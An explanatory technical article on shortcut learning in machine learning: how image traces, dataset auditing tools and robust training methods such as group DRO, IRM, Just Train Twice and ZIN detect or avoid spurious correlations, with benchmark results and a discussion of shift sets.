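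To study camera settings, they used the 40 million Re-LAION-2B images with Exif tags and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and bird pictures differed from kitchen pictures in exposure time. The researchers built three subsets of 6.4 million images with different degrees of association between topic and camera settings (V of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396) and trained models on each to match images with captions. Camera differences interfered most with the models trained on the strongest association, which were also the worst at recognising objects. The middle subset was a random sample of the tagged images, so its V of 0.255 describes the natural correlation among them. That figure may not hold for the 98% of images without tags, and it is not comparable with the ImageNet figures because it covers combinations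 of four camera settings.

These experiments are convincing evidence that correlations in the training data cause the sensitivity, but weaker evidence that this sensitivity does much harm in practice. The recompressed datasets where object recognition clearly got worse had far stronger correlations than the original ImageNet, and a model trained on the original was only mildly sensitive.

### Reducing sensitivity to invisible traces

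These traces are fragile, so developers can weaken them without knowing which ones matter. One way is *augmentation*, which randomly alters the training images so that a model cannot depend on whatever the alterations disturb. Blurring made models less sensitive to compression and resizing but had little effect on their sensitivity to camera settings. Combining blurring with random colour changes and conversion to grey reduced both kinds of sensitivity.

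Stojnić and colleagues also developed a correction for already trained models, which adds one linear layer to transform the model's features. A classifier learns to identify the compression setting from the transformed features, while the layer learns to prevent this and keep the features close to their original values. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet-1k. The last three columns show the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the two kinds of condition described above, so lower is better.

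| Method | Compression setting identified (guessing: 17%) | Objects recognised | Distraction by compression | By resizing | By type of camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 37.3% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Extra augmentation | 30.7% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Correction layer | 31.2% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The correction layer learned only from compression labels, but it also reduced the influence of resizing and cameras on the model. This is encouraging for cues that nobody has listed, because earlier work found that suppressing one shortcut could strengthen others. Together, the two methods lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points.

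Augmentation also raised accuracy on shifted test sets, from 34.5% to 37.7% on paintings and other renditions of objects and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Training on grey images could have helped with sketches directly, so these gains don't prove that camera and compression traces had been reducing the model's accuracy. The correction layer is a better test because it targets only compression. It improved accuracy on shifted data for many models, most of all for the most sensitive ones, but sometimes lowered it for less sensitive models.

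Replacing photographs with synthetic images does not solve the problem. Stojnić and colleagues trained models on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same compression. These models were about as sensitive to the traces as models trained on real photographs, perhaps because Stable Diffusion had learned to reproduce the traces along with the subjects.

### Checking recorded attributes

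Researchers need ways to search for cues that augmentation cannot remove. They can measure a search tool's hit rate only if they already know which shortcuts the data contains, so they either plant a shortcut in the data or check whether the tool rediscovers a documented one.

In July 2026, ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported on work at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration on a tool for finding bias in medical data. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of skin images from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The cancer clinic often photographs lesions next to a ruler and uses a different imaging system, so a model could learn to associate the ruler and the imaging system with cancer.

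Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe the tool, called G-AUDIT. It takes each attribute recorded in a dataset, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, and calculates two quantities. *Utility* is how much the attribute reveals about the label, measured by their mutual information:

I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. *Detectability* is how well a network can infer the attribute from the input. An attribute can create a shortcut only if it is both informative about the label and detectable. The day of the week, for example, might correlate with the diagnosis but be impossible to infer from the image.

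A network could predict that a ruler is present by recognising a cancer, which would make the ruler seem more detectable than it is. Where the diagnosis affects how the image looks, G-AUDIT therefore trains separate networks on the malignant and the benign images, so that the diagnosis can't help predict whether a ruler is present.

These are the results for ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin images labeled malignant or benign:

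| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three highest-scoring attributes are unrelated to the patient and probably reflect the clinic or the camera. The networks could infer an image's original height even though the researchers had reduced all images to the same size. This fits the evidence that resizing leaves traces in images from web collections.

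To measure how much damage a cue of this strength could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark that was always detectable and had about the same utility. They trained a model on the marked images, then tested it with the correlation reversed, and AUROC fell by about 0.2. This result is a worst case for a planted mark and does not measure how much models rely on image height or year.

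Nobody knows all the shortcuts in ISIC, so we can't calculate what share of them the audit finds. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) tested an earlier version of the audit on skin images with planted artefacts, such as compression marks. The audit detected the artefact in 32 of 36 combinations of artefact and correlation strength. The four misses all involved very light compression, which had practically no effect on the diagnostic models. The paper also tested an invented artefact that was recorded more often for malignant images but never added to any image. A network seemed to predict it better than chance, but only because the network could recognise malignant lesions, and the audit correctly found no detectable artefact.

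The tool is therefore quite reliable for the attributes it receives, but somebody must have recorded those attributes first. Drenkow and colleagues had to leave every image with a missing value out of the ISIC audit. An expert also has to judge the results, since an attribute such as age can be medically relevant.

### Grouping a model's errors

A model's mistakes may reveal a cue that nobody has recorded. Tools such as GEORGE and Domino convert each example into a list of numbers, so that similar examples have similar numbers, and then look for clusters with many errors. Domino also describes each cluster in words. Among the 1,000 cow and camel photographs, a model that relied on the background would fail on the 50 cows on sand, and a description such as "animals on a beach" would point to the cause.

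This approach needs labeled examples that break the correlation. If every cow in the data stood on grass, the model would make no such errors, so there would be nothing to group. The clusters also depend on the numbers that represent each example. If these numbers don't capture compression, badly compressed images won't form a cluster, however often the model gets them wrong.

### Language models that propose cues

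A language model can suggest cues that no one has recorded. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built a tool for text classifiers that works in three stages:

1. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The tool removes duplicates and faulty code, then checks whether each pattern correlates with a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
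3. Language models rewrite examples so that the pattern disappears but the right answer stays the same. If the classifier's confidence in the associated label then falls reliably, the tool concludes that the classifier was using the pattern.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to samples of 5,000 training examples from MultiNLI, the inference dataset, and from CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments.

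| | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns proposed | 625 | 1,695 |
| Left after removing duplicates and faulty code | 172 | 223 |
| Kept after the statistical checks | 10 | 10 |
| Used by BERT | 9 | 10 |
| Used by RoBERTa | 6 | 10 |

No one planted the cues that the tool found in MultiNLI and CivilComments. On MultiNLI, it rediscovered word overlap and negation, the best-known shortcuts in the dataset. The language model may have been trained on published papers about these shortcuts, so the results on CivilComments are more informative. The tool was not given that dataset's labels for groups of people, but it found patterns that covered six of the eight groups, all except men and women. A simpler method, which ranked single words by their association with the toxicity label, produced a list of insults and found none of the eight groups.

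The rewriting stage was also tested on two sets of film reviews, where it should not find a shortcut. Words like "excellent" passed the statistical checks, but replacing them while keeping the review's verdict hardly changed the classifier's predictions. The tool flagged none of the five patterns it could test on one dataset and none of the eight on the other. These results suggest that it raises few false alarms, although they come from one training run of one model per dataset.

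The check can also miss a cue. The MultiNLI pattern with the strongest correlation, "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, failed the check for both models. Yet removing it lowered confidence by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing some patterns that passed. It occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples for a reliable result.

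Even a cue that passes may not be spurious. In CivilComments, the pattern with the largest effect was the presence of words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are reasonable evidence that a comment is toxic. The tool can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but people have to decide whether it should. It also cannot find cues that can't be written as a line of code, such as a topic or a writing style. It would probably miss much of the Reuters house style that distinguished the real articles in the fake news dataset.

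### Recurring sounds in explanations

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) look for shortcuts in the parts of a recording that most affect the model's prediction. They find these parts by silencing short pieces of the recording, and they keep the most important 10%. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a text model looks for sounds that recur across 30 clips of the same class. A sound counts as a finding if at least three of the six models mention it.

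To create shortcuts, the researchers selected real recordings in which the target sound always occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter. They compared each classifier's performance on clips with and without the second sound. Each score below is the average of the accuracy on clips with the target sound and the accuracy on all other clips.

| Target sound | Accompanying sound | Score with it | Score without it | Relevant finding |
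|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 94% | 87% | "Laughter" |
| Car | Male speech | 90% | 77% | "Male speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | 85% | 58% | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | 89% | 71% | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog | Clock | 79% | 80% | None |

Four of the five classifiers had learned the shortcut. The tool clearly named it for three of them and hinted vaguely at it for the fourth. It correctly did not mention a clock for the dog classifier, which hadn't learned to use one.

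Bolaños and colleagues also ran the tool on five classifiers trained without the accompanying sounds. It named the target sound every time, but for applause it also reported a "beep" and an "explosion". They think the beep was music cut off abruptly and the explosion was the applause itself. An auditor would have to listen to the clips to rule out such leads. Five pairs of sounds are also too few to estimate the tool's hit rate precisely.

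### Searching inside a model

Other methods look for cues in a model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers it uses to represent inputs. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) tested 12 of these methods on artificial embeddings. They planted a shortcut by shifting some of the numbers for one group of people, and varied the size of the shift. Three methods reported a shortcut every time, even when there was none. Four others never reported one, because they need information about training or predictions that the artificial data lacked.

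Requiring at least seven of the 12 methods to report a shortcut produced no false alarms. Three methods always report one and four never do, so this rule really requires four of the remaining five to report one. The rule caught shifts of half a standard deviation or more but missed weak ones of 0.2, where only five methods in total reported a shortcut.

All of these methods require a group label for each example, but *sparse autoencoders* do not. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another model's internal activations from a much longer list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers inspect the inputs that activate each feature and name it, for example "gender" or "profession". Two features that regularly appear together where they shouldn't may indicate a shortcut that no one had thought of.

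*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why sparse autoencoders are not yet a dependable way to find shortcuts. The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on its training data. In one case the paper cites, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Changing a feature can also have different effects on different inputs, which makes it hard to confirm that the model uses the feature as its name suggests. The paper does not report how often this method succeeds in finding shortcuts.

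They also note that the names can be ambiguous, much as with the red squares and blue hearts. If every doctor in a set of translations is a man and every man is a doctor, a unit that makes the model choose masculine words could be responding to the job or the gender. Telling which would require sentences about female doctors or about men with other jobs.

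## What must a training method be told before it can avoid a shortcut?

Methods for training a model to ignore the cues people have ruled out differ mainly in the information they need. Some require a record of the cue for every training example. Others need only the source of each example, and the most ambitious are meant to work from the inputs and labels alone.

### When the cue is labeled

Developers who know that backgrounds are misleading can record the background of every training image and then divide the data into *groups*, one for each combination of label and cue. Waterbirds has four groups, since each of the two kinds of bird appears on both land and water.

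Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use these groups for *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO. Instead of the average loss, group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over f: max over groups g of E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | g]

This protects the model against any change in the mix of groups, because the average loss over a mix can't exceed the loss on its worst group. If the loss is at most 0.3 in every group, it is at most 0.3 overall, whether 5% or 95% of the waterbirds appear on land.

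The algorithm gives each group a weight q and repeats three steps:

1. It draws an example from one of the groups and computes the loss ℓ.
2. It multiplies that group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where η is a small constant, and rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. It adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the example, taking a larger step if the group's weight is larger.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 0.1. After ten draws from each group, the weights are 27% and 73%, so training concentrates on the group with the higher loss. The model does not take the group as an input, so nobody has to label backgrounds once the model is in use.

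Group DRO, like the extra weight on rare groups discussed earlier, can lose its effect once a large network fits every training example, because almost no loss remains in any group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalizing large weights much more strongly or by stopping training early. The table shows accuracy on the worst group in the test data.

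| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Unlike group DRO, ERM concentrates a network's errors in the rare groups when the network can't fit all the training data, because those groups contribute little to the average loss.

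Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. With the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. To compensate, the researchers added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 images in the largest group. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

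Much of this improvement comes from having the group labels at all. A simpler method uses the same labels to draw equally often from every group. After a wider search for good settings, Sagawa and colleagues obtained these worst-group accuracies:

| | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (cue: negation words) | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

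Equal sampling accounted for 24 of the 28 points gained on Waterbirds. But on MultiNLI it did slightly worse than ERM, apparently because training favored the rarest group at the expense of the others.

The labels can be expensive. For a toxicity detector, annotators would have to mark every identity that each comment mentions. Someone also has to suspect the cue beforehand. The guarantee covers only changes in the proportions of the chosen groups.

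### When only the source is known

Developers often know where their data came from but not which cues are misleading. An *environment* is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as at one hospital or in one year. If a cue predicts the label better in some environments than in others, that is a reason to distrust it.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this idea with MNIST's handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so even a model that reads every shape correctly matches the label only 75% of the time. Each digit is coloured red or green, and the colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

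Group DRO would still favour the colour shortcut if its groups were the two training environments. A rule based on colour has errors of 20% and 10% in these environments, while a rule based on shape has an error of 25% in both, so the colour rule has the lower worst-case error. Grouping the images by label and colour would reverse the choice, because the colour rule gets every image wrong in the groups where colour and label disagree. The same algorithm can therefore learn or avoid the shortcut, depending on how someone groups the data.

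Arjovsky and colleagues propose *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) for data divided into environments. It looks for a representation Φ, the features a network computes from its input, for which one classifier w is the best possible in every environment:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w must be optimal for Φ in every environment e

Rᵉ is the risk in environment e. If the representation Φ contains only colour, the best classifier is 80% confident in one environment and 90% confident in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. If Φ contains only shape, a classifier with 75% confidence is best in both. The same can be true of a representation that ignores the input, so the method also minimises the risk.

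Checking this requirement exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty instead:

minimise over Φ: Σ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)²]

Here w is a number that multiplies the network's output. The slope shows whether making all predictions in an environment slightly more or less confident would lower the loss there. A colour rule fitted to both environments would have 85% confidence, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. The slopes are therefore about +0.087 and −0.087, and their squares add up to a penalty of 0.015. The shape rule has no penalty, but its total loss is 0.28 higher, so λ must exceed about 19 before the method selects shape over colour.

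In the experiment, ERM scored 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained on grey images, so that it could not use colour, scored 73.0% in the test environment.

The choice of λ and other settings is a weak point. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in which most of the gains on coloured digits disappeared when researchers could not use the test environment to choose settings. Without it, they had no reliable way to tell how large the penalty should be.

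The environments must also differ in their correlations. Two random halves of a dataset contain the same correlations, so comparing them can't show which are spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, in a linear setting, invariance across the training environments carries over to new ones, but the theorem requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation. With 100 inputs and a rank of 10, that means more than 100 environments. Two were enough for the digits, but there is no such guarantee for nonlinear networks. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) cites a proof that on some nonlinear data the IRMv1 penalty has several optima, not all of them invariant.

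### When neither is known

If nobody has labeled the cue or recorded each example's source, developers can use a first model's mistakes. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains an ordinary model for a short time and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second model on a dataset that repeats those examples several times.

A first model that relies on the background misclassifies the 100 exceptions among the 1,000 photographs of cows and camels. If the new dataset includes each exception nine times, it has 900 exceptions and 900 ordinary photographs, so the background no longer predicts the animal.

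On four standard datasets, two of images and two of text, this method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ERM, closing 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It still needs some group labels. Developers have to choose how long to train the first model and how often to repeat its errors, and Liu and colleagues found it essential to make these choices using a small validation set with group labels.

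The method assumes that the first model learns the shortcut and that most of its errors are exceptions to that shortcut. If the first model relies on shape instead, its errors will be the animals with misleading or barely visible shapes. Repeating those photographs would push the second model towards the background. The errors could also include mislabelled examples, which the second model would then see more often.

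Creager and colleagues use a first model to infer environments. They search for the two-way split of the training data on which that model most strongly violates IRM's requirement, then train a new model on the two resulting environments with IRM or group DRO. If the first model uses only the spurious cue, the most extreme split puts all the examples where cue and label agree in one environment and the rest in the other. For the coloured digits, colour would then agree with the label 100% of the time in one environment and never in the other, a much larger difference than between 90% and 80%.

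On Waterbirds, this method improved worst-group accuracy by 18% over standard training. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the first model. When that model uses a mixture of the intended feature and the shortcut, the inferred environments may still be useful, as they were on Waterbirds, but they are not guaranteed to be.

### Why pooled data cannot identify the shortcut

In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove that no method can reliably avoid a shortcut using only inputs and labels. Their example has two binary cues, which we can think of as a digit's shape and colour. In the pooled data, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. The cues are independent given the label, so we can find the probability of each combination by multiplication. For example, both cues are right with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375.

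At least two different processes could have produced these data, each with two equally large environments:

- **Stable shape.** Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both environments. Colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
- **Stable colour.** Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments. Shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

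| Cues that agree with the label | Pooled data | Stable shape, environment 1 | Stable shape, environment 2 | Stable colour, environment 1 | Stable colour, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.6375 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 |
| Shape only | 0.1125 | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 |
| Colour only | 0.2125 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 |
| Neither | 0.0375 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 |

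Averaging the two environments gives the same pooled column for both processes. A method that sees only the pooled data will therefore learn the same rule in both cases, although the right cue is shape in one and colour in the other. More data would not help, because the two processes have the same pooled joint distribution. Environment labels make it possible to distinguish them, because the accuracy of shape stays at 75% across environments in one process and changes from 80% to 70% in the other.

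The paper's Theorem 1 generalizes the example. For any process that could have produced the pooled data, there is another that would produce the same joint distribution but with a different set of stable features, including at least one that was spurious under the original process.

Lin and colleagues tested the argument on two sets of coloured digits, one for each process. In the test data, the unstable cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The comparison included *Learning from Failure*, which resembles *Just Train Twice* but trains its two models together and encourages the first to rely on easy cues.

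| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, stable shape | Test accuracy, stable colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference (Creager and colleagues) | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM with only the stable cue | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Environment inference did as well as IRM when shape was the stable cue. Its first model relied mainly on colour, the better predictor, so the method learned to ignore colour. It also learned to ignore colour when colour was the stable cue, and therefore failed. ERM relied on colour both times, so it failed when shape was stable. Each method without environment labels scored below 22% on one of the two datasets, while IRM, which uses those labels, scored at least 66% on both.

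Methods that infer groups can still be useful despite the theorem, which treats every process that fits the data as possible. In practice, some processes may be much more plausible than others. If easy cues are usually the spurious ones, a method that discounts whatever a network learns first will often help, as the results on Waterbirds suggest. But developers can't check this assumption about the task with more examples from the same pool. In a task where the easy cue is the intended feature, such as sorting traffic lights by colour, the method could teach a model to ignore the feature it needs.

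### Using time, place and other records

Many datasets lack environment labels but include related information, such as the time or place of each measurement. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, learns to divide the data into environments using only this auxiliary information. It searches for the division that makes the current model's features appear least stable, and trains the model to predict well across the resulting environments.

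They prove that the method selects the right features if the auxiliary information meets two conditions, along with some technical assumptions:

- Once the intended features are known, the auxiliary information reveals nothing more about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on the auxiliary information changes how well that feature predicts the label.

For photographs of cows and camels, the month might qualify. Grass is greener in some months, so the link between background and label varies over the year. The month should not affect whether an animal with a given shape is a cow, provided the mix of cows and camels stays about the same. The label itself would not qualify because it breaks the first condition. Creager and colleagues' method has the same problem, since it assigns each training example to an environment individually and the division can therefore depend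 on the label.

One simulation had a stable cue that matched the label 90% of the time and a spurious cue that matched it 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and 70% in the second. The only extra information ZIN received was the time of each example. Its accuracy in the worst of four test environments was 85.4%, compared with 57.3% for ERM and 85.5% for IRM, which was given the true environments.

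The results on real data were more modest. One task was to recognise smiles in CelebA portraits, where the researchers had made smiling correlate with gender. ZIN did not receive gender labels but could use other annotations, such as whether a person looked young or wore glasses. With one annotation, its worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. This rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which received the gender labels, reached 75.0%.

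In another task, models learned to classify land cover from satellite measurements outside Africa and were then tested in Africa. ERM was right 58.3% of the time, and ZIN was right 62.5% of the time with climate data and 66.1% with latitude and longitude. Environment inference scored 64.8% without any auxiliary information. Lin and colleagues attribute ZIN's weaker result with climate data to the fact that climate directly helps predict land cover, which violates the first condition, but location might help predict it too.

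Auxiliary information, such as time or place, is usually easier to obtain than group labels. But someone still has to know enough about how the data arose to argue that the time or place affects the label only through the intended features.

### How often do these methods beat ordinary training?

Most of the successes above come from datasets in which researchers had created or selected a strong spurious correlation. In broader comparisons, these methods' advantage over ERM is usually small. The best-known test suite is DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in 2020 for the comparison mentioned earlier. It tests each model on an environment left out of its training data.

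The table compares four methods on DomainBed and two later benchmarks. *CORAL* makes the mean and covariance of a network's features similar across environments. The DomainBed figures are averages over six datasets and come from *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022).

| Benchmark | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
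| DomainBed, accuracy | 70.9% | 70.6% | 70.1% | 71.8% |
| Dog breeds, accuracy | 70.2% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| Pneumonia on X-rays, AUROC | 0.718 | 0.711 | 0.725 | 0.756 |

On DomainBed, the four methods are within two points of one another, and how researchers choose between trained versions of a model can matter more than the method. ERM averaged 67.0% over seven datasets when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose versions by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, but 63.8% when they chose by leaving out one training environment at a time. *ERM++* (2023) added components to ERM's training procedure and found that this produced a stronger baseline than DomainBed's ERM.

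These scores are not a fair test of group DRO as originally used. DomainBed treats whole environments as groups, which can favour the shortcut, as the coloured digits show. Many of the datasets also leave the correlation between cue and label largely unchanged.

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 152,064 pictures, made with an image generator, that show four dog breeds in six settings. In half of the tasks, each breed appears in its usual setting in 97% of its pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other. In the test, it appears only in a setting that was usual for a different breed. In the other half, each pair of breeds shares a pair of settings during training, and the two pairs swap settings in the test.

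All the methods scored 98 to 99% on pictures like those in training. On the changed pictures, CORAL scored 7.3 points higher than ERM, and 7.7 points higher with a smaller network. IRM and group DRO were much closer to ERM, and IRM did worse than ERM with the smaller network. This is good evidence that environment labels can help when a shortcut fails. But the benchmark may suit CORAL especially well, because every breed is equally common in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that matching features across environments, as CORAL does, can be a mistake when the intended feature is more common in some environments than in others.

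Medical data is a harder case because disease rates differ between hospitals. Zhang and colleagues compared eight methods, including ERM, on chest X-rays from four sources. They trained on two American collections, used a third for some of the model selection, and tested on one from outside the United States. CORAL did best on pneumonia, but its lead was smaller than the standard deviation across repeated runs of ERM, which was 0.053. When the models had to detect eight findings at once, ERM had the highest AUROC, 0.862. Models trained on the test hospital's own images scored 0.841 on pneumonia and 0.894 on the eight findings, so the methods had room for improvement.

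The researchers also created an extreme shortcut in intensive care records used to predict which patients would die in hospital. They added a column that indicated the outcome but was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions, and for 90% in the test region. They chose each model's settings in two ways, using either patients from the training regions or a separate set of patients for whom the column was wrong half the time and therefore useless for prediction.

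| Data used to choose settings | ERM | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training regions | 0.305 | 0.317 | 0.347 |
| Patients for whom the column was useless | 0.678 | 0.677 | 0.733 |

With the usual procedure, the best of the eight methods had an AUROC of 0.400, compared with 0.879 for ERM without the extra column. Using the separate patients to choose settings raised ERM's score by 0.37, far more than any change of method did. The shortcut didn't work in those patients, so they provided the information that had been missing. A developer who can obtain even a modest number of such examples should probably use them to choose between models before trying a more complicated training method.

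*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ERM with eight specialised methods on models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. The comparison used 7,402 trained networks and did not include IRM or group DRO. The table gives results for models trained on several environments and tested on another. The action recognition rows are for video with sound.

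| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Methods that beat ERM | Trained on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | 59.8% | 64.9% | 7 of 8 | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 68.9% | 71.0% | 5 of 8 | 92.8% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 7 of 8 | 99.9% |
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 4 of 8 | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal improvements. That is a little harsh, since the methods beat ERM in 23 of these 32 comparisons, and by up to 8 points on motor faults. But the method that did best on kitchen actions did worse than ERM on motor faults and sentiment, so a developer who has no data from the new environment can't tell from these results which method to use.

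Broader pretraining sometimes helped far more. CLIP, a model trained on web images and captions, identified the actions of humans, animals and cartoons with 91.1% accuracy without any training on the task, compared with 71.0% for the best specialised method. But on kitchen actions its accuracy was only 33.0%, well below that of ERM. Web images probably include many cartoons and animals, but few that show the fine differences between kitchen tasks filmed from the cook's point of view.

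## Which distribution shifts should a model be robust to?

Every way of avoiding a shortcut depends on somebody's judgement about which correlations may change. A *shift set* makes that judgement explicit. It is the collection of test distributions on which a model has to perform well, and a cautious designer picks the model with the smallest loss on the worst of them:

minimise over f: max over P in S of E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where (X, Y) follows P

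Here S is the shift set, which many papers call an uncertainty set or a robustness set. If S contains only the training distribution, the objective is the same as in ordinary training. If S contains every mixture of some chosen groups, the objective is that of group DRO.

### The same photographs, two different answers

In the earlier log-odds example, the background agrees with the label in 95% of the training photographs and the shape agrees in 90%, independently given the label. Suppose that wherever people use the model, the shape still agrees in 90% of photographs and only the background's agreement rate changes.

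| Background agrees with the label in | Background rule, worst error | Shape rule, worst error |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 95% of photographs | 20% | 10% |
| 92% to 98% of photographs | 8% | 10% |

The shape rule is better in the first case and the background rule in the second. Both ranges include 95%, so the training photographs could be the same in both cases. Photographs from several regions would show how much the background's agreement varies between regions, but someone would still have to decide whether the next region could fall outside that range.

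The crossover is at 90%. When the two cues disagree, a rule can follow the background always, never or some of the time. If it does so with probability r, and the background agrees with the label in a share q of the photographs, the rule's error is

0.10 + r(0.90 − q)

If q can fall below 0.90, any reliance on the background raises the worst-case error, so r = 0 is best. If q always stays above 0.90, r = 1 is best. A compromise between the two rules never has the lowest worst-case error, and the upper end of q's range doesn't affect which rule is best.

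Judging a model by its worst case is also a choice. Suppose q is equally likely to be any value from 85% to 97%. The background rule then has a lower average error than the shape rule (9% versus 10%) but a higher worst-case error (15% versus 10%). Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, consider the worst case more suitable for security and safety, but note that designers who can estimate how probable each distribution is may aim for good performance on a typical one.

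### Why the set can't include everything

For any fixed rule that sorts photographs into two classes, there is a distribution in which the right answer is always the other class, so the rule's worst error over all distributions is 100%. Tossing a coin has an error of 50% under every distribution, and no method can guarantee a lower one. A model that had to withstand every shift would therefore do best by ignoring its input and guessing at random. Bell and Wang (2024) make the related point in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that every correlation fails in some possible distribution, so every correlation would be spurious if non-spurious ones had to hold in all distributions.

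Ruling out changes in the labelling helps, but it isn't enough. Someone could still assemble a collection of only animals whose shapes are hidden, and the shape rule would get all of them wrong.

In many datasets, the relation between inputs and label, P(Y | X), changes from one population to another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied tables of census and traffic data from different places and years. They found 169 pairs of populations in which a model trained on one lost more than 8 points of accuracy on the other. In 87% of these pairs, a change in P(Y | X) accounted for over half of the loss. They suspect this happens because tables often lack information that affects the label, whereas a photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it.

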